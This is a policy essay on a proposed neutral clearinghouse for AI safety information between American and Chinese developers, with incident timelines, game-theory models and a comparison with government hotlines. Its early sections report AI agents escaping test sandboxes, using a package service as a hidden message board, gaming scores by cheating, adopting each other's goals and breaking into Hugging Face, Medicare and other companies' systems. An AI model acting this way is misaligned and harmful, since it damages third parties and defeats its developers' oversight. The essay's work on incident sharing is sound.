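# Neutral intermediaries for AI safety information between American and Chinese developers

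## What a safety clearinghouse is and what it would carry

A safety clearinghouse is a body that receives safety information from many parties, processes it and passes it on under agreed rules. Aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and public health all have similar arrangements. The proposal for AI is to set one up between American and Chinese developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models.

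Suppose a developer in Beijing finds that its AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can escape a sealed test environment through software that most laboratories install. Developers in California run the same software and face the same danger. The Beijing developer could publish what it knows, but attackers would read it too, and the company would be publicly admitting a failure. It could write to a rival in California, whose lawyers would wonder about its motive. Or it could tell its own government and let officials decide whether to inform the Americans. The easiest course is to fix its own machines and keep quiet.

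A neutral intermediary is a go-between that both rivals accept and neither controls. One kind is a trusted scientist who carries messages. Another is a clearinghouse, which receives reports from developers and shares them with members in both countries. Before sharing a report, staff check that it is genuine and de-identify it by removing details that show who sent it. How well this hides the sender depends on the anonymity set, the group of parties that could have sent the report, so removing a company's name does little if only two companies could have written it.

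The sender may also want a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from penalties or lawsuits based on the report. The country that holds the clearinghouse's seat, staff and records is its host state, which can put pressure on it. Capture is control of a supposedly neutral body by one party, through money, staff, law or pressure.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working through very hard hacking exercises in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through flaws in an internal service that fetches software packages, used the same service as a message board, and searched other companies'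 servers for answers to the exercises.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. For four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI had the agents responsible, but neither company had connected the two. Citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, the programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the intrusion.

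The trouble had begun two months earlier. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first note on the improvised message board on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When heavy agent traffic took down the package service on 4 July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, so they had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

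### Incident reports, safety findings and capability warnings

An incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or danger. An incident report on the July break-in would set out what the agents did, how they got out and what stopped them. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but that someone stopped, or that did no serious harm. The internet access of late May fits, and a report on it would have been worth more to other developers than the report on July, because they could have checked their own package services before anyone broke into anything. (It would also have required OpenAI to grasp what its own team had seen. A clearinghouse cannot pass on what a company has not yet understood.)

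There is already some disagreement about where to set the threshold. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes a link between the two governments that would cover only events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". That definition would exclude the May events and probably most of the other 2026 cases. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, which is a much lower bar. A high bar makes sense for alerting officials to emergencies, but a body that serves engineers would also want the small cases, because engineers learn from them.

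A safety finding is a research result about a weakness in models or safeguards, or about a way to correct one. OpenAI's review of the break-in contains several. It traces the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that look impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. On persistence, the review reports that no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 exercises, and that those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A developer in Hangzhou could act on that finding by giving its agents an acceptable way to stop, without knowing anything about Hugging Face. It would first have to check that its own agents behave the same way, because OpenAI studied only its own models, and only after the incident.

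A capability warning is notice that a model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. The American developer Anthropic came close to issuing one in 2026 when it held back its model Mythos from general release. It gave 40 large technology firms access so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Later that month, it was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access to the model through a supplier. Karson and Koh report that Mythos also worried Chinese specialists. Anthropic could have used a clearinghouse to tell those specialists what the model could do without giving them the model.

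Incident reports, safety findings and capability warnings stay useful for different lengths of time. An incident report may matter within hours, while other people's machines still have the same vulnerability. A safety finding can usually wait a few weeks. A capability warning is useful until competitors reach the same level, which may not take long. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match what its agents had done.

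Incident reports, safety findings and capability warnings differ more in what they give away. An incident report is embarrassing, may name a victim and may invite a lawsuit, but a competitor learns little from it about how to build a better model. A safety finding is less embarrassing but more useful to a rival, because an agent that cheats less is a better product as well as a safer one. Explaining the finding can also expose training methods. OpenAI, for instance, believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training its agents to work in teams. Capability warnings are the hardest to share. A rival and its country's armed forces can learn from them that something is possible, which is valuable for a research team to know before it commits its budget. De-identification helps least with these warnings, because the content itself is sensitive and the fewest developers could have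 sent it.

### What one disclosure set off

Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). By 24 July it had found three break-ins, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Two organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public on 30 July.

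The three incidents happened because a configuration error left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet, though the instructions told the models that they had no connection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the incidents. In the most serious one, a model looked for a fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into one of its databases. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

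The best evidence from 2026 in favour of sharing between developers is that break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months came to light within three days of a competitor's admission. But the admission was a public blog post, which a developer in China could read as easily as Anthropic could. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also publicly urges other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The case for a clearinghouse would therefore have to rest on information that companies publish late or not at all. OpenAI's full technical report, for example, came out on 26 August, five weeks after its first notice and three months after an agent first reached the internet.

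### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The Medicare case shows the delay at each stage between an incident and its public disclosure. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

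The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal holds aggregate figures on healthcare use, that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the delay angered the Australian government. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out hour by hour, make it possible to examine each stage of that delay.

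The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing old test and training runs. After another four weeks, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email sat there for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

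No outside body could have shortened the first eight weeks of the delay, since nobody was looking. OpenAI then waited another four weeks by choice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thinks it "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. A clearinghouse that routinely accepted incomplete reports would help with this part of the delay, and a staffed desk with a known address would help with the unread email. In cybersecurity that desk is often a CERT (computer emergency response team), which handles incidents for a country or an organisation.

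A public scandal has since led OpenAI to cut much of the delay without a new institution. It now monitors training runs as they happen and notifies first, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Two of the three victims in Anthropic's case were also unaware of what had happened. In cases like these, the developer is often the only one with evidence, which matters for the design of any reporting system.

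### Clearinghouse, hotline, regulator, investigator, database

A clearinghouse is easy to mistake for several existing kinds of body that deal with dangerous events. The table compares them in their usual form.

| Body | Who sends | Who receives | Who sees the source | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Developers in both countries | Other developers; governments if the rules allow | Its own staff | Nobody |
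| Hotline | One government | The other government | The other government | Nobody |
| Regulator | Companies under its law | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, within its own territory |
| Accident investigator | The parties to one accident | The public, through a final report | The investigator, and usually the public | The investigator, where a law says so |
| Public database | Anyone | Anyone | Usually anyone | Nobody |

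A clearinghouse most obviously lacks the power to compel developers to report. Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI has said that it would welcome one, but no regulator can compel developers in both the United States and China. No one had an investigator's powers in the Hugging Face case either. METR and Redwood Research, two independent American research organisations, produced a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they did so at OpenAI's request and covered only 7 to 13 July. The May warnings fell outside that period.

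In exchange, a clearinghouse can warn a rival without revealing who sent the warning (fourth column). In 2026, OpenAI notified people one at a time. OpenAI (2026) describes messages to the maker of the package software and to the owners of the affected services, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organisations, which were victims and suppliers. OpenAI used its company blog to reach other developers, whose agents might have been doing the same things that week.

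### Three positions

As of early December 2026, no neutral clearinghouse appears to exist between American and Chinese developers, and nobody seems to have published a complete design for one. Opinions on this gap fall roughly into three camps.

Supporters of a neutral intermediary argue that developers have the knowledge but will share it only if they stay anonymous and neither government runs the office. Others, including Karson and Koh, prefer direct contact between governments. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes emergency contact points between government agencies but concedes that much of the expertise is in companies and universities. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up their own incident channel, though in mid-November EconoTimes could not establish who would staff it (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

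The third position is to share nothing, or as little as possible. President Trump expressed the instinct behind it after the September summit, when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was speaking of American technology in general and had just agreed to the incident channel, so he evidently does not object to every warning. But a safety finding or a capability warning may contain some of the technology he does not want to share.

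## The case for a neutral intermediary

Engineers at companies are the ones who discover that an agent can leave its test environment. If the only channel runs between governments, officials must understand the engineers' warning and agree to share it before it reaches the other country, and that may take a while. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. Official contact also depends on the state of relations. Washington and Beijing held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A body that serves developers could have kept working during those two years if both governments had tolerated it.

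A company that warns another directly also admits its own failure to the competitor best placed to profit from it. An intermediary can pass on the warning without revealing which company failed.

A clearinghouse can also combine reports that make little sense separately. After receiving Hugging Face's report of the July break-in, it could have asked every member, without naming the victim, whether its agents had been running hacking exercises that week, though OpenAI might still have answered slowly.

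A neutral intermediary could also operate under rules that both sides had written. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favours exchanging incident reports with the United States, but says that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the Americans alone define. She does not propose a third party, but a jointly governed one would answer her objection better than an American scheme that Chinese participants were invited to join.

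### Who has proposed one

The case for a neutral intermediary has to be pieced together, because most of the related work argues for something else. The closest published proposal appears to be *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo. It proposes that the two governments report serious AI incidents to each other within 48 hours, through existing secure points of contact. An incident would qualify if it caused death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. The only third party is an international institute for AI security, which the memo suggests should eventually coordinate the system. Until then, the governments would report directly to each other, so each would know who sent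 the information.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts to meet somewhere neutral, like Singapore or Switzerland, find non-partisan funding and keep confidential who said what. All of that would suit a clearinghouse. But they also suggest guidelines against sharing technical specifics, so that the talks do not spread knowledge of how to build stronger systems, and a clearinghouse is of little use without those specifics. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, propose an international panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, but its job would be to inform policymakers and the public, not to relay one company's warning to another.

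A larger group favours exchange but leaves out the third party. It includes Cai, Xiao and her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao, as well as Karson and Koh, who want only two parties in the channel because more would make coordination harder and bring in competing political agendas. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority for AI security, and trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat intelligence second. Demand for sharing is therefore strong, but many of the people who want it are also thinking about how to keep foreign governments out.

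### One report, from sender to recipient

Take again the developer in Beijing whose agents escaped through software that most laboratories install. The path below is a sketch.

An engineer writes up what the agents did, which version of the software they exploited and what stopped them, and submits the report, finished or not, through an encrypted form. At this point the intermediary provides only a staffed desk and terms that the lawyers approved long ago, so nobody has to negotiate with a rival in the middle of an incident.

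Staff then authenticate the sender to confirm that the report comes from a member and not from a prankster or an intelligence service. When two companies communicate directly, the sender has to prove its identity to show that a message is genuine. An intermediary can avoid this by vouching for the sender without naming it, or by issuing a cryptographic credential that proves membership without showing which member is using it.

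Staff then triage the report, deciding how urgent it is and whether it matches anything they already have. A rival that received the same message could compare it only with its own experience, but the clearinghouse may already hold a puzzling report from California about the same software.

The staff will want to know whether the agents needed special permissions and whether their training had rewarded persistence. If a competitor asked about training, it would look like an attempt to learn trade secrets, and the Beijing developer would be right not to answer. The developer can tell the intermediary, which uses the answer to judge the danger and does not pass it on.

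Staff then de-identify the text, a step that has no equivalent in direct contact. They remove the names of the company, its models and its internal tools, make the dates less precise, and rewrite everything in a house style in English and Chinese so that the phrasing does not reveal the author. They will sometimes have to cut a detail that an engineer elsewhere would have wanted.

Someone must decide who receives the report and in what order. The software's maker probably comes first, because it can fix the software, followed by members that run it, and perhaps governments later. Two companies dealing directly would make this choice under pressure, and whoever heard last would take offence. A clearinghouse can follow a rule that its members agreed on beforehand.

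The intermediary then relays the warning to both countries at the same time and in the same words, so neither gets a head start. A recipient that cannot tell whether the warning came from a compatriot or a rival has to judge it on its content.

Recipients report back on whether they found the flaw and whether the repair worked. If they did this directly, the Californian company would have to admit to the Beijing company that it had the same weakness. The intermediary can instead tell the sender that, for example, four of nine members were vulnerable. This information is useful to the sender and may be the best reward it gets.

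Finally, staff delete the original report and the correspondence after a fixed period and keep only the de-identified version. A rival that received a letter directly could keep it indefinitely. But staff can fulfil their promise to delete only as far as the host state's law allows, and members cannot easily check whether the files have been deleted.

These nine steps take time. When a malicious program is spreading from machine to machine, a telephone call works better, so a workable clearinghouse would need an emergency procedure that sends out a bare technical warning first and completes the remaining steps afterwards.

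### Why a go-between may hear more than a rival

Game theory gives a reason to expect franker reports. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), considers an institution in which everyone reports separately and confidentially to a trustworthy mediator, who then advises each of them on what to do. The arrangement is a communication equilibrium if nobody can gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring the advice while the others report honestly and follow the advice.

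Myerson's central result, the revelation principle, is that such a mediator can reproduce whatever rational parties would achieve under any other institution. In the proof, the mediator asks each party for the truth, works out what lies they would have told under the other institution and what outcome those lies would have produced, and recommends that outcome. Since no party could gain by changing its strategy under that institution, none can gain by lying to the mediator. An ideal mediator therefore never does worse than direct contact.

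An example that *Noisy talk* (2007) credits to a 1991 book by Myerson shows how it can do better. In the example, a message travels by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The payoffs below are for a version of that game, to which this report adds a story about AI. A rival knows that the sender has had an incident but not whether the flaw is in software they share or in the sender's own system. The two cases are equally likely. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first.

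| | Rival repairs the shared software | Rival runs a routine check | Rival exploits the sender's trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw is in shared software | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Flaw is the sender's own | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose messages always arrive and the sender writes only when the flaw is shared. The rival can then infer from silence that the flaw is the sender's own, and exploits it. The sender would get 0 by staying silent and 1 by sending a false warning, so it sends one. The rival foresees this, ignores all warnings and runs the routine check. On average the sender gets 1 and the rival gets 2.

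If a go-between passes on only half of the warnings, at random, silence no longer gives the sender away, because a true warning may have gone missing. The routine check is then as good for the rival as exploitation. A sender with a flaw of its own gets 2 by keeping quiet and 1.5 by lying, so it keeps quiet, and the rival can trust the warnings that do arrive. Losing half of the warnings therefore raises both sides' average payoffs, to 1.5 and 2.25.

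No safety body could justify discarding half of its true warnings, but it can withhold the sender's name and the details a rival could exploit.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) develops the point for disputes between states, where no outsider can impose a settlement. Two sides divide a prize, and fighting destroys part of it. Each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak, and a weak side is tempted to pose as strong. The mediator meets each side separately. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split instead of giving the strong side more. The strong side accepts because it can't rule out that its opponent is also strong. A weak side can therefore admit weakness without always getting a smaller share. To deter bluffing, the mediator must sometimes walk away when both sides claim to be strong.

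Suppose fighting destroys 30% of the prize, a strong side that fights a weak one wins all that remains, and each side has a 50% chance of being strong. The paper's formulas then give a 20% chance of conflict under the best honest exchange of direct messages and 12.5% under the best mediation. The mediator ends talks with half of the pairs in which both sides claim to be strong, and hides that one side is weak in 37.5% of the unequal pairs.

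### Which assumptions fail here

A mediator's commitment to walk away is the hardest feature to reproduce in a clearinghouse. Hörner and colleagues say that a mediator who can't make that commitment may do no better than direct talks. The nearest equivalent would be cutting off a member that lied or leaked, even when the clearinghouse had an urgent warning for that member. A body that exists to prevent harm would find this very hard to do, and its members would know that.

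Whether a mediator helps also depends on the kind of secret. In the model, each side hides its strength, which affects what the other side would get from a fight. Other research that the paper cites finds no advantage in a mediator when a side hides only how much a fight would harm it. A report to a clearinghouse contains both kinds of secret. The flaw in the shared software directly affects the recipient, so the theory applies. The sender's legal exposure and embarrassment mostly affect only the sender, so the theory offers much less support for using an intermediary there.

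An engineer in California can install the software and see whether an agent gets out. This helps the intermediary, and it differs from the model, which assumes that nobody can check the claims.

The theory also assumes that people play the best available equilibrium. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested whether they do. Pairs of participants bargained over a resource, either after messaging each other or through a computer that ran the optimal mediation programme. Messages to the computer were significantly more sincere, but peace was no more frequent, partly because hiding the opponent's type works only if everyone is fully truthful. After even small lapses, participants can gain by rejecting some of the mediator's proposals.

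That should worry anyone who treats frank reporting as proof of a safer outcome. But it is less damaging to the case for a clearinghouse than for a peace mediator, because a clearinghouse does not need both sides to accept a bargain. Casella and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which only one side had a secret, a situation closer to that of a developer submitting a report. In that experiment, a go-between that garbled messages made people more truthful and moderately improved their payoffs.

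### Why the recipient might not believe it

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, raises a different objection to neutral mediators. In his model, a mediator has some information of its own about whether one side is willing to fight, and can pass it to the other side, which must decide how much to concede. If the mediator says that the opponent will fight, the listener offers more and war becomes less likely. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say this whether or not it is true, so the listener learns nothing from it. The listener believes only a mediator that leans somewhat towards the listener's side, since such a mediator would not recommend a needless concession.

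An intermediary that cares only about safety has the same problem as a mediator that cares only about peace. Its staff have a reason to make every danger sound grave, because an alarmed developer is more likely to check its systems. After a few false alarms, members stop reading the warnings. They would be most suspicious of a warning that would delay a company by a month and might have come from a rival that would benefit from the delay.

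The intermediary's motives don't matter when it passes on an incident report or a safety finding, because recipients can test these for themselves. They do matter for capability warnings, which recipients cannot test without the model. For these warnings, Kydd's result suggests that staff whom American developers regard as their own should vouch for them to Americans, and staff whom Chinese developers trust should do so in China. The clearinghouse would then be neutral as a whole, even though its individual staff were not. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that mediators are also more credible if they would suffer badly from being caught in a deception, and that those from democracies face this risk because a free press is likely to expose them. The press could not scrutinize a clearinghouse that works in confidence, so outside auditors would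 have to.

Kydd also doubts that a mediator gets better information. A party that would bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff the mediator, if the mediator believes what it hears and the opponent believes the mediator. He expects useful mediators to have their own sources. For a clearinghouse, that means laboratories, test machines and people who know how to use them.

### When reporting pays

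A developer's decision comes down to a comparison. Let b be the benefit of taking part in the exchange, p the chance that somebody identifies the developer from its report, and c the cost if that happens. The developer reports if b is greater than p times c. With b = 2 and c = 10, in any unit one likes, reporting pays only if p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1 the developer comes out ahead by 1, and at p = 0.5 it loses 3. (How small p can be when only a few companies could have written the report is a separate problem.)

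In these numbers, all of b is a reward for reporting. But members gain mostly from each other's reports, and if the clearinghouse sends those to everyone, a developer gets them whether it reports or not. Suppose the feedback and repairs from a developer's own report are worth 0.5, and the reports of others are worth 1.5. With open access, only the 0.5 counts, and the developer reports only if p is below 0.05. If only contributors receive reports, the full 2 counts again and the limit returns to 0.2, so the clearinghouse can tolerate four times the risk of exposure.

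The rule makes it harder to get started. Suppose the 1.5 comes from six other contributors at 0.25 each, and p is 0.1, so the expected loss from reporting is 1. A developer then gains by joining only if at least three others are contributing. If everyone waits for three others, nobody reports, although all seven would be better off if they did. Somebody would have to go first at a loss, or the founding members would have to agree to start together.

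A contributors-only rule also encourages developers to submit trivial reports just to gain access. And it keeps warnings from the developers that share least, whose agents are as capable as any of breaking into other people's systems. The sensible compromise is to send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve the detailed findings, the statistics and the staff's analysis for those who contribute. This weakens the incentive to contribute somewhat, but mostly by sharing freely the reports that would be most harmful to withhold. Members should also have to submit their own reports before reading others'. In Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller, honesty depends on each reporting without having seen the other's report.

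The comparison leaves out the risk of staying silent. If an unreported incident has a one in ten chance of becoming public, with a loss of 10 to the developer, and an early report would have prevented that loss, then reporting is worthwhile up to p = 0.3. Public anger over OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case suggests that the loss is real. But the same case suggests that the chance of exposure can be low, and a company that expects an incident to stay hidden gains little from reporting it.

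### False reports and staff who cannot judge them

A developer could use the clearinghouse to mislead. It might invent a flaw that sends rivals on a two-week search, recommend a repair that makes their models worse, or exaggerate a capability to look further ahead than it is. Authentication helps deter this because staff who know the sender can expel it. The credential that hides the sender even from staff gives honest members the most protection, but it removes that penalty unless it lets staff block an offender without learning its name. Invented flaws are the lesser worry because recipients who test for them will find nothing and say so. An exaggerated capability warning could go uncorrected for months and persuade a rival, or its government, to spend more on catching up.

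The staff need to be skilled to catch any of this. Analysing the Hugging Face break-in took specialists such as METR and Redwood Research. A small office that cannot tell a serious escape from a misconfigured server will overlook an important report or alarm everyone with a trivial one, and it would lose the members' trust either way. It could instead pass reports on labelled as unverified and leave the testing to recipients. That is honest and quick, and would probably be enough for software flaws, but it gives up much of what the intermediary was supposed to add.

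Most people with the skills to judge the reports work for the developers. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have a joint working group of developers from both countries review the reports, so skilled reviewers would read them, but those reviewers would work for the senders' competitors. Full-time staff with no other employer would protect senders better, but the clearinghouse would have to outbid the laboratories to hire them. Engineers borrowed from member companies for a year or two would also know enough to judge the reports, but they would then return to companies that compete with the senders.

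## The cases for direct government contact and for not sharing

Supporters of direct government contact want offices like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to exchange warnings with Chinese counterparts. Government evaluators at least do not work for a sender's competitors. CAISI has the largest group of them in Washington, and according to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it test their models.

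### A channel between civilian agencies

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) want the American and Chinese governments to set up a dedicated channel for urgent AI incidents. Civilian agencies would run it, because political disputes disrupt military contacts especially easily. Participation would be voluntary and create no enforceable duties. Officials would use the channel to share technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. They would handle intelligence, disputes over AI policy, and attacks that one government blames on the other elsewhere.

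The State Department could lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Karson and Koh expect that the Cyberspace Administration could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain.

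A direct government channel requires less coordination because it has only two parties, and it should be faster than the existing channels. The Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Software can do damage in far less time, as the malicious package in Anthropic's tests did. But a government can quickly pass on only what a company has already told it, and Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped. They would start anyway, because those systems may take too long to mature.

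Governments can also act on a warning, while an intermediary can only recommend action. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from public use (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

A government can also explain its own intentions. If officials in Beijing found American AI agents inside a ministry's network, they would have to decide whether they were under attack. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Washington could tell Beijing that it had not sent the agents. A clearinghouse could send an anonymous notice describing what the agents did, but it could not speak for the American government.

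Supporters of direct contact disagree about how much to attempt. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, think that is unrealistic. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet often to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's, so the governments would not need to negotiate.

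### A standing dialogue on a naval model

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also for IAPS, propose something closer to an institution, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In the AI dialogue, the two sides would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A hotline doesn't provide for these reviews, which would let the two sides work out why a warning arrived late or caused confusion and change the procedure before the next warning.

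A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them from the military. This would involve companies directly, whereas Karson and Koh would reach them mainly through CAISI. But many engineers in these subgroups would describe their company's failures only briefly, because their own government, a foreign one and perhaps competitors would be listening.

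The naval agreement has lasted. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two militaries met under it in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, when they reviewed how the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft had worked that year. Godek and Elmgren conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The comparison with AI is weaker on control, because navies command their own ships while private companies run the AI agents.

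### What the governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, but Asia Society points out that Washington had issued no matching statement by June. In the first official round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how it would work.

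On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary had not listed that topic.

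Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it does not cover accidents at companies. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", as Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reports.

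As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a separate AI round in November. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round, held one quietly or let the date pass. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes could find no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, and the accounts of the meeting do not specify either. Neither government has announced a role for companies, which Lim and Kok call a key missing element.

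The arrangement also depends on trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade truce expires in January, and in late November Beijing was already objecting to reports of new American tariffs. Karson and Koh see a risk that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part in an incident channel. Their safeguard is that neither government would use the channel as a bargaining chip if both feared AI incidents about equally. This is plausible for a standalone channel, but it is harder to count on when the same officials are bargaining over tariffs.

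The previous attempt also shows that a leaders' agreement guarantees little. The dialogue held in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the change of American administration. Asia Society blames the choice of participants, who were diplomats and security officials from bodies without the technical capacity to evaluate models. MacCarthy and Schonander remember the American team as technical and the Chinese team as political, which pulled the discussion towards trade. In both accounts, too few people in the room could discuss models with a counterpart. CAISI would supply such people on the American side, but it is unsettled. The White House pushed out its new head in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic.

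### Unanswered calls

China's record with hotlines is the main objection to a government channel. The two countries set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, show how seldom such contacts have worked in a crisis:

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
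| 2001 | An American and a Chinese military aircraft collide | China's Foreign Ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the presidential election | The top American general reassures his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | The Speaker of the House visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general cannot reach their counterparts |
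| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses a call over the defence link |

Karson and Koh give a harsher account of 2001, in which calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered. Even 12 hours would be far too long when a malicious program is still spreading.

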